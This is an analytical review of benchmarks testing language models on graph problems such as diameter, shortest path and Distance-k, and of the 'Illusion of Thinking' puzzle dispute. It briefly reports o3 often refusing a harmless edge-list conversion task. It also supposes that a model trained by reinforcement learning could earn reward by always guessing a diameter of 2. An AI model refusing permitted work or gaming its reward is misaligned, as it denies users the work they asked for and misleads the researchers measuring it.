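Xu and colleagues later tested o4-mini on larger graphs, with these results:

| Task | 20–30 nodes | 30–50 nodes | 50–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 92.0% | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| Cycle check | 95.6% | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| Shortest path | 88.6% | 58.1% | 68.5% |
| Diameter | 34.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| BFS order | 32.5% | 35.4% | 10.2% |
| Triangle counting | 17.5% | 8.3% | 2.9% |

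As graphs got larger, o4-mini's gap between shortest-path and diameter scores shrank from 54 points to 20, then grew to 28. It shrank because the model got worse at shortest paths, and its slightly higher diameter scores may come from guessing. A smaller gap on larger graphs therefore doesn't indicate progress. Qwen2.5 72B's gap also fell, from 43 points to 24 on graphs of 50–100 nodes, as its shortest-path score dropped to 33.3%.

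The middle column is hard to interpret. o4-mini did better on shortest paths in graphs of 50–100 nodes than in graphs of 30–50. Its BFS score rose on the 30–50 group, although Xu and colleagues describe BFS accuracy as dropping sharply there. Some error margins are 11 points or more, which could explain much of this unevenness.

GrAlgoBench covers more sizes and more reasoning models. The next table shows the percentage of questions in its exploration tasks that four Qwen3 systems got right, judged by each system's most common answer. The Instruct and Thinking models both have 235 billion parameters, but only the Thinking model is a reasoning model.

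| Nodes | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 84 | 98 | – | – |
| 16–30 | 59 | 83 | – | – |
| 31–50 | 35 | 69 | 87 | 96 |
| 51–80 | 16 | 51 | 79 | 89 |
| 81–120 | 7 | 21 | 41 | 52 |
| 121–160 | 7 | 9 | 28 | 28 |

Each improvement lets the model handle larger graphs before its accuracy collapses. The 32B model drops below 50% at 31–50 nodes with reasoning off and at 81–120 with reasoning on. The 235B Thinking model stays above 50% until the largest group of graphs. In that group, it scores the same as the Instruct model, and the 32B model gains almost nothing from reasoning.

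Reasoning still gave an advantage in the DeepSeek family. On graphs of 121–160 nodes, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. R1 had the highest score of any model on graphs of that size, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (37%) and GPT-5 mini (36%). But R1's score is the same whether its most common answer must be right or just one of its answers. That would be surprising if its answers varied, so the score may come from a single answer per question.

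The benchmark's usual limit of 32,768 tokens per response also affects these scores. It is generous for one search but not for a search from every node. Here is the approximate number of entries each would read, based on the benchmark's average graph in each group:

| Nodes | One search | A search from every node |
|---|---|---|
| 31–50 | 180 | 7,100 |
| 51–80 | 315 | 19,400 |
| 81–120 | 537 | 52,500 |
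| 121–160 | 816 | 113,400 |

Even at one token per entry, a model couldn't write out all the searches for a graph in the two largest groups. Names like "Saint-Fiacre Seine-et-Marne" take several tokens, so it would probably also run out of space in the 51–80 group, where reasoning stopped helping Qwen3-32B with the diameter. A model can still take shortcuts, and the diameter graphs may have more or fewer edges than the average, but some of the failures on large graphs may happen because the model lacks space, not because it can't carry out the method.

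The limit can't explain the results on Distance-k, which needs just one search. On graphs of 121–160 nodes, Zhang and colleagues found that the most common answer was right for 10% of questions with Qwen3-32B, 13% with GPT-5 mini and 33% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At this size, these reasoning models often couldn't complete a single search correctly, so they had little chance of finding the diameter by repeating it.

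### Easy and hard questions in GT Bench

GT Bench compares reasoning models with larger general ones on a wider range of problems. Xu, Wang and colleagues divided its questions into an easy half and a hard half, with these percentages of right answers:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.2 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 53.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 30.4 |
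| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 28.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3 | 64.1 |
| o3-mini | 98.7 | 75.1 |

The three reasoning models took the top three places in both halves. QwQ-32B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 27 points on the easy questions, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. Its lead was only 8 points on the hard questions, so reasoning training helped less there.

QwQ's strength also seems fairly specific. Xu, Wang and colleagues compared the hard scores with ratings from Text Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. QwQ rated lowest of the eight models for following instructions, below even Llama 3.1 8B, but it was among the top three for coding and mathematics, along with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

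The labels "easy" and "hard" depend mostly on the graph rather than the question. Connectivity is always labeled easy, as is deciding whether a graph's nodes form two groups with edges only between them. Four other problems, including counting all the cycles, are always labeled hard. Every other problem is labeled easy on trees and sparse graphs and hard on dense graphs, so shortest path appears in both halves. The models did far better at deciding whether a dense graph has a Hamiltonian circuit, which is labeled hard, than at finding the diameter of a tree, which is labeled easy.

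An overall score of 98.7% doesn't by itself show how o3-mini did on tree diameters, but it does set a minimum. The easy half consists of 22 equally large combinations of problem and graph type, and tree diameter is one of them. If the test sample kept those proportions and every one of o3-mini's mistakes was on tree diameters, it would have got

22 × 1.34% ≈ 29%

of them wrong. It must therefore have been right at least 70% of the time. Since all eight models together averaged about 37%, the other seven can't have averaged more than about 32%.

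This is good evidence that a reasoning model from early 2025 could usually find the diameter of a tree with 29–31 nodes. Two searches are enough to find a tree's diameter, so o3-mini needed far fewer steps than it would have for a graph with many cycles. It also scored at least 70% on shortest-path questions about sparse graphs of 14–20 nodes. The two scores differed by at most 30 points, but the exact gap is unclear.

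### Training on graph problems

The methods so far improve reasoning in general, but researchers have also trained models directly on graph problems. According to Xu, Wang and colleagues, the G1 project used reinforcement learning on generated graph problems to make a small model better than far larger ones. They also cite Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who continued a model's training on 10.9 billion tokens of graph problems and found that it improved at mathematics and logic as well.

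Gains in overall accuracy don't show whether the gap has closed, because training can help much more with one task than another. When trained on more examples, Sanford and colleagues' small transformer became nearly perfect at shortest path but improved only slightly at counting triangles. They didn't test diameter.

One reason to expect the diameter to be difficult to learn this way is that it is the largest distance in the graph. Saparov and colleagues' networks could search hardly any farther than the distances in their training data. Two random nodes are usually a moderate distance apart, so a model trained mostly on such pairs would see few examples of the distances that decide the diameter.

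The other reason is that a model can score well by guessing. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for its final answer. A model trained on dense random graphs, most of which have a diameter of 2, could earn most of the reward by always answering 2, and it would also score well on similar graphs. Researchers would have to test it on graphs with larger and more varied diameters to find out whether it had learned to search.

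Fine-tuning may also partly teach a model the surface features of its training prompts. This would explain why Herbst and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make models more sensitive to node labels and edge order.

Xu, Wang and colleagues built a system that chooses formats and breaks problems into steps without changing the main model. With its help, Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on the easy half of GT Bench, and slightly outperformed QwQ-32B on the hard half. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other models ran without the system, but it shows that better presentation and guidance can improve results as much as switching to a much larger model. Phi-4 remained far behind o3-mini.

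### What is known about newer models

GraphOmni, GrAlgoBench and GT Bench include no models newer than 2025, so their scores can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform. The strongest relevant result for a more recent model comes from Tomlinson and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 had near-perfect accuracy on reachability in graphs of up to 101 nodes. Qwen3-32B did far worse on Distance-k in graphs of 81–120 nodes, where its most common answer was right 20% of the time. But reachability only requires determining whether a path exists, and the graphs were different.

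GraphWalks, the OpenAI long-input test that Zhang and colleagues mention, can't settle the question either. Its questions ask for the result of a breadth-first search or for a node's parents (the nodes with an edge leading to it). A high score would show that a model can look up and follow edges through a very long prompt, but not that it can compare the distances between all pairs of nodes, which a diameter question also requires.

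## What does failure on a graph task show about a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model that gives the wrong diameter most likely couldn't carry out a long calculation reliably in writing. It can usually produce the right method, since models that fail in text can often write a program that gets the answer right. On large graphs, some failures also come from the test, which may allow too short an output for the full calculation. There is much less evidence that transformers are incapable of the calculation.

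### Three explanations

Each of the main explanations for these failures predicts different results:

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: a transformer can't do the computation | Failures continue beyond some graph size, however many steps the model writes and however it was trained | The same network succeeds when it writes more steps |
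| Execution: the model knows the method but slips during a long calculation | Errors vary between attempts, and become rarer when a computer runs the steps | The model fails as often on short calculations, or can't write a correct program |
| The test: it bans tools, allows too few tokens or asks unanswerable questions | Scores recover when researchers change the rule | The model goes wrong long before it reaches any limit |

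More than one of these can apply to the same score.

The architecture limits what a model can answer in a single forward pass, and GPT-5.2 needed written steps to answer reachability questions on larger graphs. But a long enough chain of thought removes the theoretical limits on a single pass, so they don't explain why a reasoning model fails after writing thousands of tokens.

Graph tasks don't seem to be difficult only for transformers. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares language models with graph neural networks on 70 GraphGym tasks whose answer is a single value. The graph neural networks averaged 45.5%, while the language models averaged 39.3% in text and 61.1% when they wrote programs. The graph networks led the language models' text answers by only about 6 points, even though they were designed for graph data and trained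 separately for each task.

### What changes when a model can run code

Zhang and colleagues gave three reasoning models a tool for running programs and told them to use it. The table shows how often each model's most common answer was right on graphs of 121–160 nodes, first in text and then with code.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 42.2% → 88.0% | 83.3% → 88.0% | 70.0% → 99.0% |
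| Distance-k | 10.0% → 96.7% | 33.3% → 100% | 13.3% → 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0% → 84.0% | 0% → 90.0% | 0% → 100% |

Distance-k (counting the nodes within k steps of a given node) is the most informative row because the working for its single search should fit easily within the benchmark's token limit. GPT-5 mini still got only 13.3% right in text. It scored perfectly with code, so it understood the question, which leaves errors in reading the graph or following the search. If the model had to type the graph into its program, it must also have copied about 400 edges almost perfectly, so misreading would be an unlikely main cause.

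This experiment didn't include diameter questions, but Hu and colleagues tested them on GPT-4o-mini with a method called Simple-RTC. The model first rewrites the problem without its data. It then writes a short program to extract the graph from the prompt, designs an algorithm in pseudocode, and turns the pseudocode into Python, so it never has to follow an edge itself.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini in text | With Simple-RTC |
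|---|---|---|
| GraphWiz | 51.6% | 92.7% |
| GraphArena | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| NLGraph | 41.4% | 99.3% |
| GraphQA | 61.3% | 99.9% |
| GraphInstruct | 59.9% | 99.9% |

On GraphArena's large graphs, the diameter score rose from 1.6% to 100% and the shortest-path score from 42.6% to 99.4%. The gap between the two tasks disappeared, as one would expect if it came from the amount of work, since a computer runs 30 searches as reliably as one.

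Writing code doesn't guarantee success, however. GraphTeam, an earlier system that also used GPT-4o-mini to write programs, found every diameter on GraphArena's small graphs but only 6% of those on the large ones. One possible reason is how the graph gets into the program. Simple-RTC extracts it with pattern-matching code, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

GraphGym shows how much the location of the graph matters. These are average scores over six families of models:

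| Nodes | Code, graph in a file | Code, graph in the prompt | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7% | 77.9% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 52.3% | 38.8% |
| 1,000 | 71.4% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| 10,000 | 46.3% | 14.2% | 10.4% |

The GraphGym paper attributes the remaining fall in the file column mainly to programs that ran out of time or memory. Missing graphs, which seem to affect about 42% of the questions at 10,000 nodes, may explain more of it. If the average counts those questions as wrong, the models got about 79% of the others right, slightly more than they did on 10-node graphs.

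The difference between 46.3% and 14.2% must come from the prompt, which at this size is about 117,000 tokens long for a sparse graph. The scores in the middle column don't depend on copying the graph correctly, and the algorithm is no harder because the model needs the same function as in the file version.

### Does a correct program show reasoning?

A model can answer a diameter question with one line of code that calls a library function. This shows that the model can identify the problem and choose the right function, but not that it can carry out a breadth-first search itself, or even explain how one works.

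For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept code out of their main tests, as did Xu, Wang and colleagues in GT Bench. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated Apple paper about puzzles, compares the issue to a mathematics exam. A student may complain that software can do the integrals instantly, but the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

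Hu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that designing the algorithm is what requires reasoning, and that earlier tests underestimated models by making them imitate a computer. To test design without help from a library, they collected 239 graph problems from programming competitions. Simple-RTC solved 33.7% of the test cases, while GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3% in text. Two systems that rely on library functions and stored examples solved 8.7% and 3.0%. Using a stronger reasoning model for the design step raised Simple-RTC's score, so the test seems to measure an ability that a library can't supply.

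GraphGym gives similar results. On graphs of 10 nodes, the strongest models reached 97.8% on classical tasks when they wrote code, but scored between 72.5% and 85.0% on problems from a programming-practice site. When the graph was in a file, the programs' average accuracy also fell from 74.1% on single tasks to 52.9% on questions that combined four.

The objection to library calls is right, but the code results are still relevant. They rule out one explanation for a wrong diameter, that the model can't identify what to compute, but they don't show whether it can do the computation without running code. It doesn't need that ability when it has a code tool and a clean edge list. The ability matters more when the relationships are scattered through a long document and nobody has written them down as edges, because a program can't search a graph until someone has extracted it.

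### Graphs too large to read

A program is also of limited use when nobody has the whole graph. Maurya and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks*, tested models on this problem with the EstGraph benchmark, whose largest graph has 2.39 million nodes, too many to describe in a prompt. The model instead gets statistics from random walks, which start at one node and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen neighbour.

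The number of nodes that two random samples share gives an estimate of the graph's size. If two random samples of 100 nodes have 10 nodes in common, the graph has roughly 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000 nodes. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Maurya and Liu use a slightly corrected version of this formula for their conventional estimates but don't prescribe a method for the language models.

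On artificial graphs, the models' median error was below 20% in many cases, and OpenAI's o3 came within 4% on one group of random graphs with 10,000 to 100,000 nodes. Errors were much larger on five real networks, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had median errors between 19% and 66% when the walks were adjusted to visit all nodes equally often. A conventional method using the same kind of walk did worse on four of the five networks, but sampling directly from a full list of nodes gave errors below 1%. The models sometimes gave estimates several times too high.

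The diameter isn't one of EstGraph's tasks, but one task uses two measures that depend on distances. The models had to name the 20 highest-ranked nodes by each of three measures:

| Measure | What it depends on | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Roughly, how often a random walk visits the node | 81.0% | 27.5% |
| Closeness | Distances from the node to all others | 35.0% | 9.3% |
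| Betweenness | How many shortest paths pass through the node | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The percentages are the share of the 20 nodes answered correctly. The gap here probably has a different cause from the familiar one between lookup and distance questions, though the two look similar. A random walk largely reveals PageRank but gives little information about shortest paths. Even a perfect reasoner might do badly at closeness with so little information, so these low scores don't fit any of the three explanations. To interpret them, one would need to know how well a good statistical method does with the same data.

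Maurya and Liu also put a whole graph in the prompt as an edge list and asked models to convert it into an adjacency list, which takes no search. The models left out edges and invented others, more often as the graphs grew, though reasoning models made fewer errors. For this test the researchers replaced o3 with GPT-4.1 because o3 often refused the task or ran out of time. A benchmark that counted those refusals as wrong answers would have wrongly recorded them as reasoning failures.

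### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about what such failures mean began in June 2025 with the Apple paper. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

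Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary models before failing. As they approached the size at which they failed, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities and that there was a basic limit to how much extra reasoning could help them.

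Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the tests. It makes three main objections:

- Listing the moves takes about 10 tokens each, so long solutions don't fit into the output. Some models also said that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so the models lost marks for failing to do the impossible.
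- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The objection about output length is much weaker, because Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens have room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models misjudged how much room they had. The result with programs is based on few trials, as Lawsen says, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that probably appears many times in the models' training data.

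In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and responded to the objection that output length explained the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's estimate, a model has written only about 400 tokens of the list by then, so neither a limit on output length nor a decision to stop early explains the error. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it did no better. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with as few as three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

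A separate team, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. This removes most of the problem of length, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

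The evidence now favours the explanation that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because they make errors in carrying out the method. They can state the method and write it as a program, but they lose track of where they are while following it, well before they reach the token limit. River Crossing shows that the number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a short solution may require a search through many dead ends, while a long one can repeat a simple pattern. Neither puzzle shows that a transformer could never do better.

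### How far the dispute applies to graphs

Graph tests have some of the same problems, but not to the same degree. A diameter question asks for one number, so a model can shorten its working and still be correct, while a shortened list of Tower of Hanoi moves is wrong. But searching from every node of a typical GrAlgoBench graph with 81–120 nodes takes more working than the benchmark's token limit allows. Output length is therefore a better explanation for failure on diameter questions at this size than for failure on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but it does not explain failure on graphs of 20–30 nodes.

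Graph tests may also contain questions without an agreed answer. Zhang and colleagues report the average edge connectivity of their graphs, which is the smallest number of edges whose removal would split a graph in two. This number is 0 for a disconnected graph and at least 1 for a connected one, so the average of 0.81 for graphs of 121–160 nodes means that at least 19% of them are disconnected. That doesn't matter for finding the heaviest triangle, but if any of these graphs are in the diameter task, their diameter has no agreed value.

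Adding descriptions of algorithms to GraphGym's prompts raised scores by only 1 to 3 points, a fairly close parallel to the finding that instructions didn't help. The parallel to the drop in effort is weaker, because o4-mini's reasoning on GraphOmni did get longer on larger graphs, though it grew far less than the amount of work the tasks required.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, used graphs to test whether reasoning models collapse as problems become more complex. They argue that the models look extraordinary on NLGraph because its problems aren't very complex. They built DeepRD, a dataset whose difficulty they can raise without limit, and used it to test graph connectivity and planning proofs in ordinary language. Accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems were complex enough. They conclude that the models don't generalise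 beyond the complexity of their training examples.

The drop is good evidence that high scores on small graphs don't carry over to larger ones, but weaker evidence about why. Larger graphs may be too unlike the training data. But a small chance of error at each step also produces a steep fall once there are enough steps, even if the model has learned a fully general method. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing problems that need the same number of steps but differ in how much they resemble the training data. If unfamiliarity is the cause, accuracy should be lower on the less familiar problems. The drop shouldn't be read as a permanent limit, because the point at which accuracy collapses can change from one generation of models to the next, as GPT-5.2's near-perfect reachability scores suggest.

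### Do graph scores predict other abilities?

A graph test would be more useful if its scores predicted how well models do on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GrAlgoBench with those on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LongBench-v2 (understanding of long texts) and MMLU-Pro (broad language understanding). They highlight the correlations with the first two, 0.77 for GPQA and 0.60 for LongBench-v2. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. They conclude that GrAlgoBench measures skills close to those behind general reasoning.

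The small number of models makes these correlations uncertain. The benchmark's main results cover 24 models or settings. If all 24 went into the correlations, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.53 to 0.90 for GPQA and 0.26 to 0.81 for LongBench-v2. With only 10 models, the interval for LongBench-v2 would include zero. These calculations also treat the models as independent, although many derive from Alibaba's Qwen family.

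Even a firm correlation could reflect only general ability. Larger and better-trained models do better at most things, so a small model will score below a large one on almost any difficult test. A stricter comparison would take models of similar general ability and check whether those that are better at graphs are also better at something else. The correlations also combine nine tasks, so they don't show whether the diameter score alone predicts anything.

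Xu, Wang and colleagues compared eight models' hard GT Bench scores with their Text Arena ratings and concluded instead that graph reasoning differs sharply from general language ability. Their main example is QwQ-32B, which has strong graph scores but a poor rating for following instructions. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their figures, with and without QwQ-32B.

| Text Arena rating | All eight models | Without QwQ-32B |
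|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Coding | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Following instructions | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Longer queries | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Without QwQ-32B, graph scores are as closely related to instruction-following scores as to coding scores, so this one model accounts for nearly all of the contrast. QwQ-32B shows that a model can be good at graph problems and poor at following instructions, but a sample of eight models is too small to show how common that is.

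Training experiments could provide stronger evidence than correlations because they change one thing and measure the effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a model on graph problems and found that it improved at mathematics and logic, which suggests that some of what it learned is general. Showing that graphs in particular caused the gains would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of tokens of other step-by-step problems.

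Other results show little transfer even from one set of graph problems to another. GraphWiz, a model trained on nine graph tasks, scored 54.2% on its own benchmark, 17.0% on NLGraph and 0% on the competition problems that Hu and colleagues collected. Hu and colleagues found that GraphWiz applied learned solution templates to questions where they didn't fit. GCoder, which was trained to solve graph problems with code, scored below its own base model on GraphGym. Both are small models with narrow training, so their results don't contradict the report of gains in mathematics. But they show that a model can improve a great deal on a graph benchmark without becoming better at reasoning about graphs in general.
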